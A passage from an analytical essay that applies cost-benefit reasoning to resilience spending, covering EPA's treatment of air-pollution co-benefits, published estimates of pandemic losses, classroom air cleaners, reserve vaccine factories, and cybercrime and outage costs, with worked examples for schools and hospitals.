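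a₁ = x₁ + γ₂x₂ and a₂ = x₂ + γ₁x₁,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the spillovers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that both spillovers are 0.5 and the total cost is x₁² + x₂². The cheapest way to cut pollutant 1 by 10 is to set x₁ at 8 and x₂ at 4. This costs 80 and also cuts pollutant 2 by 8. A rule aimed directly at pollutant 2 could achieve the same cut of 8 for only 51.2, as the critics say. But pollutant 1 would then fall by 6.4 instead of 10. The direct rule saves 28.8 and gives up 3.6 units of the original target, so it is the better choice only if each of those units is worth less than 8.

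The direct rule looks clearly better only to someone who ignores its effect on pollutant 1. That is a good answer for EPA, but it helps an advocate of AI resilience less. Suppose pollutant 1 stands for engineered pandemics and pollutant 2 for flu. Someone who relies on the present-threat test has agreed not to count the benefit of stopping engineered pandemics, so they cannot use that benefit to defend air filters against a cheaper flu programme. A sceptic might accept that the filters are worth their price and still prefer to spend the money on flu vaccination.

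Aldy and colleagues also reply that the cheaper policy is only an alternative if somebody adopts it. EPA left out the benefits of reducing fine particles when it withdrew its legal finding in support of the mercury rule in May 2020. Three weeks earlier, it had proposed not to tighten the national standard for those particles. Similarly, anyone who opposes air filters because vaccination is cheaper should be able to say who will pay for the vaccination.

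The other main objection is double counting. Gray (2015), whom Aldy and colleagues quote, argued that other rules already required the reductions in fine particles that EPA was counting. Aldy and colleagues agree that this can happen. EPA's guidelines deal with it by telling analysts to assume full compliance with every earlier rule, including rules that nobody has yet obeyed. An analyst can then count only what the new rule adds. (A baseline that nobody can observe is therefore fairly normal in this work, though a world without AI is harder to imagine than one in which factories obey the law.)

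The added benefit can be zero. If a new rule forces a plant to install equipment that also reduces fine particles, the plant may save money by running its other particle controls less, letting emissions rise back to the legal limit. Aldy and colleagues call this regulatory rebound. If plants keep emissions below the old limit, the extra reduction is a real benefit and should be counted. Something similar could happen in a school that installs filters and then shuts its air vents in winter to save on heating. The N for the filters should be the net improvement in the air, not the improvement the filters would have made with the vents open.

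### EPA's decision to stop valuing the benefits

In January 2026 EPA issued emissions standards for new power-plant turbines. It estimated what the standards would cost industry but put no money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. When the agency proposed tighter standards in 2024, it had estimated those benefits at up to $670 million, according to *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (Reilly, 2026).

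EPA cited uncertainty, saying past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions are much lower and the remaining effects are harder to measure. It also complained that most or all of the measured benefits of many rules came from reducing fine particles and ozone, which those rules did not regulate. The agency told Axios, for *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that not monetising health effects is different from not considering them. It plans to resume monetising them once its models are good enough, but gave no date.

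Some of the doubts about the estimates have substance. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the estimates depend on observational studies, because researchers cannot run randomised trials of polluted air, and that EPA treats all fine particles as equally toxic. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, replies that EPA has published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, with repeated outside review. It adds that costs are uncertain too. EPA discussed its cost estimates in six lines, conceded that they might be too high, and published them anyway.

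Dudley, a longtime critic of EPA's use of co-benefits, agrees in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* that EPA has tended to exaggerate these benefits, but rejects leaving them out and asks for most-likely estimates and a reasonable range. That seems right, because a reader who sees a cost and no benefit will tend to treat the benefit as zero, and almost no one in the dispute would defend an estimate that extreme.

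The practical effect is less certain. Jeff Holmstead, a former senior EPA air official, told Axios that the change probably won't alter the outcome of any rule, because the agency had mostly used these figures to win support. But Jana Milford reports in *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (Issues in Science and Technology) that EPA has since issued weaker standards for waste incinerators than it proposed in 2024, again without estimating the lost health benefits.

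The present-threat test also leaves out an uncertain benefit. Leaving it out is safe when a harmless measure passes, but a funder who rejects a measure for failing the test makes EPA's mistake of treating a hard-to-estimate benefit as zero.

### Errors a reviewer should look for

The most common error is probably crediting one avoided loss to two measures. Suppose that respiratory infections cost a city 100 a year. Air filters alone would save 60 and a vaccination campaign alone would save 50. Each costs 45 a year, so each is worth buying alone. But adding the two savings gives 110, which is more than the total loss. If the measures work independently, the filters leave a loss of 40 and the campaign halves that, so together they save 80. Buying both costs 90, so the package isn't worth buying. Once the city has the filters, the campaign saves only another 20.

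A reviewer can catch double counting by asking what each measure adds to those already in place or paid for. Different departments often prepare the proposals, so somebody also has to add up the losses the departments claim their measures will prevent. If a hospital counts the same avoided shutdown as a benefit of its backup power, its staff training and its new software, at least two of the claims are too high.

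The other error, choosing which threats to count according to the result one wants, is harder to prove. Anyone who has seen the table for DNA screening knows that the programme passes only if AI-assisted misuse counts, so advocates may find good reasons to count it and opponents may find equally good reasons to exclude it. Aldy and colleagues found a similar pattern in EPA's rules of 2019 and 2020. The agency excluded co-benefits when it withdrew the mercury finding. In a proposal for the oil and gas industry, it relied on a co-benefit, lower methane emissions, to argue that separate methane limits were unnecessary. It also counted changes in traffic deaths when it revised the fuel economy standards. A consistent rule about co-benefits could not have produced all of these decisions, although this does not establish anyone's motive.

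The best protection is to define which hazards, people and years count before estimating anything, and to use the same definition for every competing proposal. If the estimates have already been made, the reviewer can ask for N under each plausible definition, as in the screening table. If the verdict depends on the definition, the proposal should state which one it uses and why.

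## Estimating the payoff against natural disease outbreaks

To estimate what a pandemic defence is worth, an analyst needs to know how often outbreaks of each size occur, how much damage they do, and what share of that damage the defence would prevent. Multiplying the damage from an outbreak of each size by the yearly chance of one that size, then adding up the results, gives the expected annual loss.

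| Outbreak | Yearly chance | Damage | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Large | 1% | 500 | 5 |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

Total damage averages 16 a year, so a defence that prevents a tenth of it saves an average of 1.6 a year. At a 4% annual discount rate, saving 1 a year for twenty years is worth about 13.6 today, so the present payoff N is 1.6 × 13.6, or about 22. A defence that costs 15 passes because N is greater than its cost.

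If an analyst leaves out the extreme outbreak, perhaps because nothing like it has happened in living memory, N is about 8 and the same defence fails. The published estimates have the same weakness on a larger scale.

### What pandemics cost in an average year

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) produced the best-known estimate in *Pandemic risk*, but it covers only influenza. They used a curve that gives the yearly chance of a loss exceeding any given size, as insurers do for floods. They fitted it to historical records going back to the 1700s, including six pandemics that each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population. For worse pandemics they relied on modelled data, some of it from the insurance industry. One industry exercise put the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1%.

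The result was a yearly average of 720,000 deaths and a loss of about $500 billion, or 0.6% of global income. Hardly any year would look like that, since most have no pandemic and a few have millions of deaths. Lost income, which is all that most earlier studies had counted, comes to about $80 billion a year. Most of the $500 billion is therefore the value Fan and colleagues placed on the deaths.

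Six years later, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, covered epidemics of all kinds. They built on work by Marani and colleagues, who had listed 476 epidemics since 1600 and found usable figures on deaths and duration for 271 of them. Large epidemics are too rare to estimate their current frequency from recent data, but the four-century record includes periods before antibiotics, when conditions were different. Marani and colleagues therefore used the long record to estimate how much rarer large epidemics are than small ones, and the most recent twenty years to estimate how often epidemics of any size now occur.

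The long record gives about a 2.7% chance that a detectable epidemic is as intense as Covid. Seven of the last twenty years in the data had a detectable epidemic, so the yearly chance of an outbreak that intense is 7/20 of 2.7%, which is a little under 1%, or about once in 105 years. The method assumes that the mix of small and large epidemics has stayed the same since 1600, even though medicine has changed how often they occur.

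Glennerster and colleagues then added up the costs of deaths, lost output and lost schooling, and estimated a total of $712 billion a year. Deaths account for 73% of that.

The newest of the main estimates is much higher, averaging 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics and another 26,000 from diseases such as Ebola. It comes from *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, who used computer simulations because they consider the historical record too sparse and too dated to project forward. The simulations account for viruses passing from animals to people, air travel, and weak or war-torn governments. They give an event as deadly as Covid a 2% to 3% chance each year. A summary from the Center for Global Development puts the chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills around 10 million people at 4.2% a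 year, or 35% over a decade.

| Estimate | Outbreaks covered | Expected deaths a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Pandemic influenza | 720,000 | $500 billion |
| Glennerster and colleagues | Epidemics of any kind | About 240,000 | $712 billion |
| Madhav and colleagues | Respiratory pandemics and viral haemorrhagic fevers | 2.5 million | Not estimated |

The figure of 240,000 deaths is not in the paper by Glennerster and colleagues, but it follows from their inputs. The two dollar figures are close even though the death estimates behind them differ widely. Glennerster and colleagues expect a third as many deaths as Fan and colleagues, yet arrive at a larger loss.

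Part of the explanation is the dollar value assigned to a life. Glennerster and colleagues value every life worldwide at $1.3 million. If income accounts for about $80 billion of the loss that Fan and colleagues estimate, the remaining $420 billion comes to less than $600,000 per death.

The other part is economic growth. The expected loss for 2021, the base year in Glennerster and colleagues' model, is about $427 billion. They assume that income per head, and with it the value of a life, will grow by 1.6% a year indefinitely, and they convert the rising losses into a constant annual loss with the same present value. This multiplies the base-year loss by 1.67 at a 4% discount rate and by 5 at a 2% rate, which gives $2.1 trillion a year with no additional deaths. The $427 billion is the better starting point for valuing a purifier that will last ten years, since the larger figures include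 growth from decades after it has worn out.

### Rare outbreaks carry most of the loss

In Glennerster and colleagues' formula, outbreaks at least as intense as Covid account for nearly 90% of expected deaths. Outbreaks at least as intense as the 1918 flu account for more than half, assuming the common estimate that the flu killed 32 million people. The formula gives outbreaks at least that intense a yearly chance of about 1 in 800. Grilo (2024), in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, fitted curves from a similar family and found that 94% of expected epidemic deaths come from outbreaks that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, or about 8 million people today.

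The reason is how fast the chance of an outbreak falls as its size grows. On the curve fitted by Fan and colleagues, doubling the size of a very large pandemic makes it about 2.5 times rarer. Twice the deaths at 1/2.5 of the chance means that each doubling adds about a fifth less to the expected loss than the one before. On the curve from Marani and colleagues, doubling the size makes an outbreak only about 1.6 times rarer, so each doubling adds about a fifth more than the one before. This curve has no finite average unless someone chooses a maximum outbreak size.

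Glennerster and colleagues cap the intensity of outbreaks at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year. This is the intensity of the 1918 flu if it killed 100 million people, the highest estimate they found credible. Halving the cap lowers the expected annual loss from $712 billion to $494 billion. Removing it, so that only human extinction limits the size of an outbreak, raises the loss to $1,486 billion, and nearly all of the increase comes from deaths. The choice of cap therefore matters about as much as the frequency of pandemics, since halving the frequency lowers the loss to $356 billion. There is little evidence to guide the choice, because no recorded pandemic of modern times has exceeded the cap.

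A low cap on outbreak severity is the cautious choice for the present-threat test. If a measure passes with the cap set at the level of the 1918 influenza pandemic, a sceptic cannot object that the case depends on an unprecedented plague. The analyst should also ask whether the measure would work in the outbreaks that account for most of the expected loss. A defence that prevents a tenth of the harm in a mild pandemic and none in a catastrophic one prevents much less than a tenth of the expected loss.

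Researchers also disagree about whether outbreaks are becoming more frequent. Madhav and colleagues say that they are, and that for some viruses the rise is exponential. Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, checked the sources cited for many such claims and found that the sources often don't support them. One influential paper states that infectious diseases are emerging at an unprecedented rate, but it cites a study which found that new outbreaks peaked in the 1980s and then declined. Another paper states that two new viruses a year have spilled over into humans for a century, but the figure in its source is the rate at which scientists discovered viruses, which depends on funding and laboratory methods.

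This criticism weakens the three estimates unequally. Madhav and colleagues build the drivers of spillover into their simulations, so their estimate of 2.5 million is the most vulnerable to it. Glennerster and colleagues assume only that the rate of the past twenty years will continue, which they note is low by historical standards. Fan and colleagues rely mainly on past pandemics. Bell and colleagues make a good case that the rise is poorly documented, but a flat rate would still produce losses of hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

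The high estimate has had influential support. *Global health 2050* (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024), the report of a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet, describes the continuing risk of death from pandemics as exceptionally high. This is not independent confirmation, because Dean Jamison also co-wrote the 2017 influenza estimate and the new simulations.

### Whose deaths count

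Fan and colleagues estimate that high-income countries would suffer about 28,000 of the 720,000 expected deaths, or 4%. A rich country that counts only its own residents therefore leaves out at least 96% of the deaths. It leaves out a much smaller share of the monetary loss, because the method places a higher value on the lives of people with higher incomes. The expected loss is a little over 0.3% of national income in high-income countries and 1.6% in lower-middle-income ones.

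Glennerster and colleagues value a life at $1.3 million worldwide, a figure they take from the economist Sweis, who puts the value of a life in the United States at $7.2 million. An American agency could defend either number, or could give foreign deaths no value, and that choice would change its N far more than most arguments about virology could. The global estimate changes less across the range that Glennerster and colleagues test, rising from an annual loss of $592 billion at $1 million per life to $832 billion at $1.6 million.

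### How much infection does cleaner air prevent?

Air cleaners are useful every winter, so the case for them need not rest on their benefits in a pandemic. Whether they are worth buying still depends on how many infections they prevent, which is hard to measure.

If the air in a room is well mixed, the amount of virus in it settles at a level inversely proportional to the rate at which ventilation, filters or ultraviolet lamps remove or inactivate it, so doubling that rate halves the level. Infections fall by less than half, because people also infect each other at close range and in places the equipment doesn't reach. Suppose a pupil catches 40% of their respiratory infections from the shared air of a classroom. Halving the virus in that air would prevent at most about 20% of the pupil's infections, and fewer if the pupil avoids an infection at school but later catches it elsewhere, such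 as from a sibling.

Field trials have had trouble measuring an effect of this size. Around 1940 the engineer William Wells installed ultraviolet lamps in schools near Philadelphia, and measles spread much less in the treated classrooms. Later school trials did not find such a large benefit, and one common explanation is that the children also mixed on buses and elsewhere outside the treated rooms. More recently, a randomised trial in Australian care homes recorded somewhat fewer respiratory infections with ultraviolet lamps on, though the difference in its main comparison could have been due to chance.

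The effect of air filters on infections in schools is hard to measure, partly because infections come in clusters. Twenty cases in one classroom are closer to one observation than to twenty, so a convincing trial needs many buildings over several winters. A laboratory test can't replace such a trial, even if it shows that a filter removes nearly every particle that passes through it, because it doesn't account for pupils' exposure during the rest of the day. For the calculation below, it is best to treat the share of infections prevented as unknown, somewhere between almost nothing and 20%.

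### A worked example: air cleaners in a school

Kaufman's school superintendent loses $50 in funding for each day a pupil is absent. Suppose that air cleaners, including filters and electricity, cost $500 a year for a classroom of 25, or $20 per pupil, and that respiratory infections keep each pupil home for three days a year. A real district would need to use its own figures for both the cost and the number of sick days.

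Let e be the share of pupils' infections that the cleaners prevent, and assume that absences fall in proportion. The district then saves 3 × $50 × e = $150e per pupil. If e is 10%, it saves $15, which is less than the cleaners cost. The district breaks even when e is about 13%.

A national calculation has to leave out the $50, because the money the district loses stays in the state's budget, and include the cost to families instead. If an absence costs a household an average of $100 in missed work and childcare, the saving is $300e per pupil. When e is 10%, the saving is $30, and the measure pays for itself on seasonal absences alone. It breaks even when e is 6.7%.

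Fan and colleagues estimate the annual loss from natural pandemics at 0.3% of income in high-income countries. In a country with an income of $60,000 per head, that is $180 per resident per year, or $1,080 per pupil if there are six residents for each pupil. Cleaner classrooms would prevent a much smaller share of this loss than of the pupils' own infections, since most residents don't spend their days in a school. If the share is a fifth of e, the extra saving is $216e per pupil, or about $22 at an e of 10%.

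The table varies the two inputs with the weakest support, e and the expected pandemic loss. For the pandemic loss, it uses half and three times the central figure, roughly the range that Glennerster and colleagues get when they change one assumption at a time. All amounts are yearly savings per pupil, to compare with the cost of $20.

| Share of pupils' infections prevented (e) | Seasonal absences only | With pandemic loss of $90 per resident | With $180 | With $540 |
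|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6 | $8 | $10 | $19 |
| 5% | $15 | $20 | $26 | $47 |
| 10% | $30 | $41 | $52 | $95 |
| 20% | $60 | $82 | $103 | $190 |

The cleaners pass regardless of the pandemic figure used if they prevent more than 6.7% of infections, and fail even with the highest figure if they prevent less than about 2%. The frequency of pandemics affects the result only between those two values. A research funder would therefore probably learn more from a large trial in schools than from another model of the next pandemic.

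Schools may also close in a severe pandemic, as most did during Covid, and air cleaners prevent no infections in empty classrooms. An analyst who expects closures should use the first column. But cleaner air might allow schools to stay open. Lost schooling makes up 11% of the expected loss in Glennerster and colleagues' estimate, so keeping schools open would add considerably to the benefit, though it would be hard to guarantee in advance.

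The example leaves out seasonal deaths, which could outweigh everything in the table. Suppose that seasonal respiratory infections kill 10 in every 100,000 residents each year. At $7.2 million a life, the annual loss is $720 per resident, four times the pandemic figure. If the share of these deaths that cleaner classrooms prevent is also a fifth of e, the extra saving is $864e per pupil, or $86 when e is 10%. The cleaners would then break even at an e of only 1.7%, without counting any pandemic.

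That test is much easier to pass, and a sceptic should examine why. Most of the people who die are old, so the saving depends on children passing fewer infections to their grandparents, which a trial that records only school absences would not measure. It also depends on valuing the last years of a frail person's life at the same $7.2 million as the whole remaining life of a young adult. Fan and colleagues note that the value people place on avoiding death varies with age, and that assigning it a monetary value remains controversial. The estimate should therefore list seasonal deaths separately from absences and pandemics.

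### Defences that sit idle until an outbreak

Zaremba lists protective equipment alongside indoor air cleaning, but they differ financially. A stockpile of masks does nothing about this winter's flu if it stays in storage, so its whole present payoff comes from outbreaks that may not occur before the masks expire. Any error in the estimated frequency of those outbreaks therefore causes a proportional error in the estimated payoff.

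*Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*, which used data from Israel, assumes one pandemic every 33 years because there were three in the previous century. It weights every outcome by that chance, so assuming one pandemic per century instead would cut the expected benefit of the same stockpile by about two-thirds.

A defence that sits idle between outbreaks can still be worth far more than it costs. Glennerster and colleagues propose that the world pay for enough spare vaccine factories before the next pandemic to vaccinate 70% of all people within six months. The programme would add capacity for 24 billion courses a year. They estimate that each course of yearly capacity would cost $1.50 for mRNA vaccines, which would make up a third of the total, and $3 for other types, for an initial cost of $60 billion. Equipment wears out at about 8% a year, so upkeep would cost another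 $5 billion annually.

They compare the programme with a world that also rushes to build factories, but only once a pandemic has begun. This is a fair comparison, and stricter than comparing it with no vaccines at all. Building in advance meets the 70% target about seven months sooner. Through the end of the next serious pandemic, the programme costs $35 billion more than waiting, in present value (C in the test), and prevents $539 billion more in losses (N).

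The estimated net gain remains positive even if the assumptions are far off. Halving the chance of a pandemic reduces it from $504 billion to $293 billion. Glennerster and colleagues found that waiting became the better choice only when they cut the chance by a factor of 20. The avoided losses in output and schooling justify the programme even if every death is valued at zero.

The assumptions about vaccines deserve more doubt than the ones about frequency. In the model, there is an 80% chance that at least one type of vaccine succeeds, and the epidemic ends once 70% of people are vaccinated. Many countries had large waves of Covid after passing 70%. Glennerster and colleagues allow for this kind of shortfall by crediting vaccines with only half of the harm they might prevent. Lowering that share to 30% still leaves a gain of $288 billion, and it would have to fall to about 3% to eliminate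 the gain.

*Impact of the 100 Days Mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Immunization Economics, 2024) separately models the Covid pandemic and estimates that having vaccines within 100 days of identifying the virus could have prevented 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Investment in manufacturing and health systems would have raised this to 11 million, so most of the modeled gain comes from getting a vaccine sooner. Glennerster and colleagues emphasize production, since most of the two-year wait for enough Covid vaccine came after the vaccines had been approved. The two results are compatible, but a funder shouldn't rely on the $504 billion figure alone to choose between faster research and spare factories.

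The vaccine programme has a larger margin than the air cleaners but is harder to keep going. If an outbreak as intense as Covid comes once in 105 years, there is a 91% chance of no such outbreak in a given decade. Even if the chance is 2% to 3% a year, as Madhav and colleagues estimate, most decades would pass without one. A finance minister looking back over ten years would usually see $60 billion spent on factories, ten years of upkeep and no emergency. The air cleaners produce a result every winter that the school can at least try to measure.

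Idle equipment can also stop working without anyone noticing. During Covid, Emergent BioSolutions, an American company with contracts to hold vaccine capacity in reserve, failed to deliver because of contamination at its plant. Glennerster and colleagues recommend encouraging the owners of reserve factories to make ordinary vaccines in them between pandemics, which would keep staff trained and show whether the production lines work. Their model assumes that renting out the factories recovers 70% of the yearly cost. The reserve in their calculation is therefore used much more than a warehouse of masks would be, which is partly in line with Kaufman's argument for using clean-air measures every day.

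## Estimating the payoff against ordinary cybercrime and computer failures

The present payoff of a cyber defence might be easier to estimate than that of a reserve vaccine factory, because computers break down and criminals attack them every day, while decades may pass before an outbreak requires the factory. The calculation is the same as for pandemics, with incidents in place of outbreaks.

Suppose a company suffers an attack once every five years and loses $300,000 each time. A security contract that prevents a third of this loss saves $20,000 a year, so it passes the present-threat test at a price of $15,000 a year and fails at $30,000. If each attack also costs the company's customers $300,000, the contract saves $40,000 a year in total and passes at either price, though the company gets only half the benefit.

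The average loss is the hard part to estimate. For ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until the organisation pays, available figures range from a few thousand dollars to more than a hundred million.

### What the FBI's total includes

The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers victims' reports to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), lists just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, 26% more than the year before. About 85% of those losses came from fraud, so the total is a poor basis for arguing for better-secured hospitals. Fake investments alone accounted for $8.6 billion, and offline backups would not have prevented those losses. Another $3 billion went to criminals who posed as a colleague or supplier by email and asked for a payment.

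Ransomware accounts for 3,611 of the complaints and $32.3 million of the losses, or about $9,000 per complaint. That is implausibly low for an attack that can stop a hospital from accepting ambulances. The FBI says the figure normally excludes lost business, staff time, damaged equipment and the fees of the specialists who restore the systems. Some victims report no loss, and others report directly to an FBI field office, so the total omits them.

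For 2025 the FBI also reported 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. Subtracting them doesn't produce the strict N, partly because some victims never knew that AI was involved. This hardly affects the ransomware figures in this data, because only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI and none of them reported a loss.

To account for unreported crimes, the Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is 7.1 times the FBI's figure. The federation's estimates for cryptocurrency losses and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have applied one multiplier to everything. People may well be more likely to report a loss of $50,000 than one of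 $50, in which case a single multiplier exaggerates the total. Applying the multiplier to the $32 million ransomware figure raises it to only about $230 million, which still excludes the cost of closed wards and idle staff.

### Why the average is hard to find

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveys businesses about cybercrime rather than relying on complaints. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year. Most were phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages. Ransomware was reported by 1% of businesses, down from 3% a year earlier. The median cost of a business's most disruptive incident was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000.

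The expected loss can be large even when the median loss is zero. If 950 of 1,000 businesses lose nothing, 49 lose £1,000 each and one loses £5 million, the median is £0 but the mean is about £5,000, and 99% of it comes from one business. The test requires the mean, and a survey can easily miss the one business that accounts for most of it. DSIT acknowledges that very costly incidents are rare and hard to measure in a survey of this size. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) says that DSIT should state the margins of error more plainly.

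If the survey does reach a large victim, the estimate can be too high instead. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people that represents a population of 200 million. Each dollar of claimed loss adds $200,000 to the national total, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion, whether or not the claim is true. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two doubtful answers from an identity theft survey of about 5,000 people. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the estimate.

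Such errors don't cancel out, because a reported loss can be far too high but can't be below zero. The problem is worse when victims are rare. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half of the people who report losses weren't victims.

Florêncio and Herley treat a large gap between the mean and median loss as a warning sign, and would discard any estimate that does not show how concentrated the losses are. In older IC3 figures, the mean was nearly ten times the median. But their criticism applies less strongly to the IC3 total than to a survey, because a false complaint for $50,000 adds only $50,000 to the total. The same complaint would add about seven times as much to the Consumer Federation's estimate.

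Their advice helps a reader recognise a bad estimate, but readers still can't get the mean from a published median. Estimating the mean requires a separate study of the large losses. American surveys of household wealth have the same difficulty, so researchers for one survey interviewed 3,824 ordinary households and another 438 from much wealthier groups. A cybercrime study could combine a random sample of businesses with the accounts and insurance claims of every known large victim.

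The consultancy KPMG modelled the losses from cyber attacks for the British government in DSIT's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks*. It used existing surveys, its own industry data and expert judgement, partly because new surveys would have had poor response rates. DSIT's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* puts the resulting estimates at an average of almost £195,000 for a significant attack on a business and £14.7 billion a year for the country.

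Dividing the second figure by the first implies about 75,000 significant attacks a year. The survey estimates about 70,000 non-phishing cyber crimes against businesses, with a median cost of £250. The two counts may not cover the same events. If they roughly do, nearly all of the £14.7 billion comes from a small minority of attacks, and the accuracy of that total depends on how well KPMG modelled that minority.

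### Which losses a defence can claim

In 2011 a report for the government put Britain's annual loss from cybercrime at £27 billion, mostly from the theft of companies' secrets. Few experts believed it, and the Ministry of Defence asked for a better account. In response, Anderson, Barton and colleagues wrote *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, which separates three kinds of cost. Direct losses, such as stolen money and the time spent resetting accounts, fall on the victim. Indirect losses fall on society because a type of crime exists, for example when people stop trusting online banking. Defence costs are everyone's spending on prevention and the inconvenience it causes.

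The three amounts can differ enormously. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on keeping spam out. Measuring the problem by the criminals' income would miss nearly all of it. But the $1 billion belongs in N only if the proposed measure would let people stop spending it. Arresting the network's owners might do that, but buying another spam filter adds to the spending.

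Anderson and colleagues wrote that a company may invest in protection as far as this reduces its own direct costs, while a government may also count indirect losses. They concluded that the world should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* reached much the same conclusion seven years later.

The FBI has some evidence in favour of responding quickly to fraud. In 2025 one of its teams asked banks to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers worth $1.16 billion, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58%. Victims don't always get frozen money back, and the banks might have stopped some transfers without the FBI. Still, a funder can check these figures against bank records, and most cyber defences don't produce figures that can be checked this way. Police can do less to help a hospital under attack from a gang in a country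 that won't arrest its members.

Large attacks also harm organisations that the attackers never breached. After an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, its suppliers lost orders too. According to RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan, and the Bank of England judged that the attack had contributed to slower national growth. The guarantee costs taxpayers £1.5 billion only if the borrower fails to repay, so it is not itself a loss of that size. The suppliers' lost income, minus whatever they earned by catching up later, is closer to what an analyst needs.

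### A failure with no attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but the crashed machines could not start normally, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Hospitals postponed appointments and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

Parametrix, which analyses outages for insurers, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Health care companies lost the most, about $1.9 billion. The estimate excludes smaller firms, public bodies and everyone outside the United States.

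Suppose that a failure of this size happens once every ten years and that the damage grows in proportion to the time computers are down. The expected annual loss is then $540 million. Halving the recovery time would save $270 million a year, an average of $540,000 for each of the 500 companies. The once-a-decade frequency is a guess from one event, and damage may not be proportional to time, since a shop can survive an hour without its tills more easily than a week. The experience of the airlines does suggest that recovery time matters a great deal. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million, while its main rivals were back to normal days sooner. (Delta and CrowdStrike blame each other for the delay.)

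This is about as clear a present payoff as a cyber defence can have, because there was no criminal and so nobody has to decide whether AI helped one. The same spare machines and practised repairs would also be useful after an attack. But the software that failed was itself a defence, so an analyst who counts the attacks that security software stops as a benefit should subtract the outages it causes.

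### A worked example: security and recovery at a hospital

Suppose a hospital is considering a programme that costs $300,000 a year. Part of the money pays people to install security updates and replace computers that no longer receive them. The rest pays for offline backups, spare machines and regular practice in restoring the hospital's systems. Suppose also that the programme halves the expected loss from ransomware by preventing some attacks and shortening others. The cost and the effect are invented, and a real hospital would need its own figures.

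American health care suffered 460 ransomware attacks in 2025, more than any other critical sector, according to FBI figures cited by the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026). The country has about 6,100 hospitals, so each hospital's yearly chance of an attack would have been 7.5% if every attack had hit a different one. Many victims were probably clinics, laboratories and other organisations, which lowers the figure, while unreported attacks raise it. The calculation below uses 4%.

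Evidence on the loss per attack is much weaker. Scripps Health, a group with five hospitals in San Diego, put the cost of a 2021 attack at $112.7 million, or about $22 million per hospital, most of it lost income. That attack was unusually bad, so we assume a typical one costs a hospital $10 million. The programme then saves 4% × 50% × $10 million, or $200,000 a year. It would save about $5,000 if we used the British average for a significant attack, roughly $260,000, and $180 if we used the FBI's average of $9,000 per complaint.

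The hospital's systems also fail without an attacker. Suppose that a bad update or broken equipment costs it $1 million once every ten years, and that better recovery halves this loss, saving another $50,000 a year. This raises the hospital's own payoff to $250,000, which is still less than the programme's cost of $300,000, so the programme fails the test.

The payoff to the country can be smaller than the payoff to the hospital, because some patients whom the hospital turns away go to other hospitals, which earn the income it loses. If that accounts for $3 million of the $10 million, the country loses only $7 million, and the national payoff falls to $190,000 before we count any harm to patients.

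That harm can be serious. Andrew Bailey, the FBI's co-deputy director, told the AHA that attacks divert ambulances, postpone surgery and delay cancer and heart treatment. The health policy researchers Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. A related count found 374 attacks on health care providers in the same period, which would mean one death for every six to nine attacks. The rate for hospitals is probably higher, because many of the attacks hit providers without overnight patients. The estimate also leaves out most younger patients.

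The table values each death at $7.2 million, the American figure used earlier for pandemics, and assumes the programme prevents half the deaths. All amounts are yearly savings, which can be compared with the cost of $300,000.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Hospital's own losses | National losses, without harm to patients | With one death per four attacks | With one death per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
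| 2% | $150,000 | $120,000 | $138,000 | $192,000 |
| 4% | $250,000 | $190,000 | $226,000 | $334,000 |
| 7.5% | $425,000 | $313,000 | $380,000 | $583,000 |

The programme fails in every column at a 2% chance of attack and passes in every column at 7.5%. Counting deaths changes the result only in the middle row, and only if there are at least three deaths for every four attacks. That rate seems high given the Medicare evidence, though not impossible for a large hospital.

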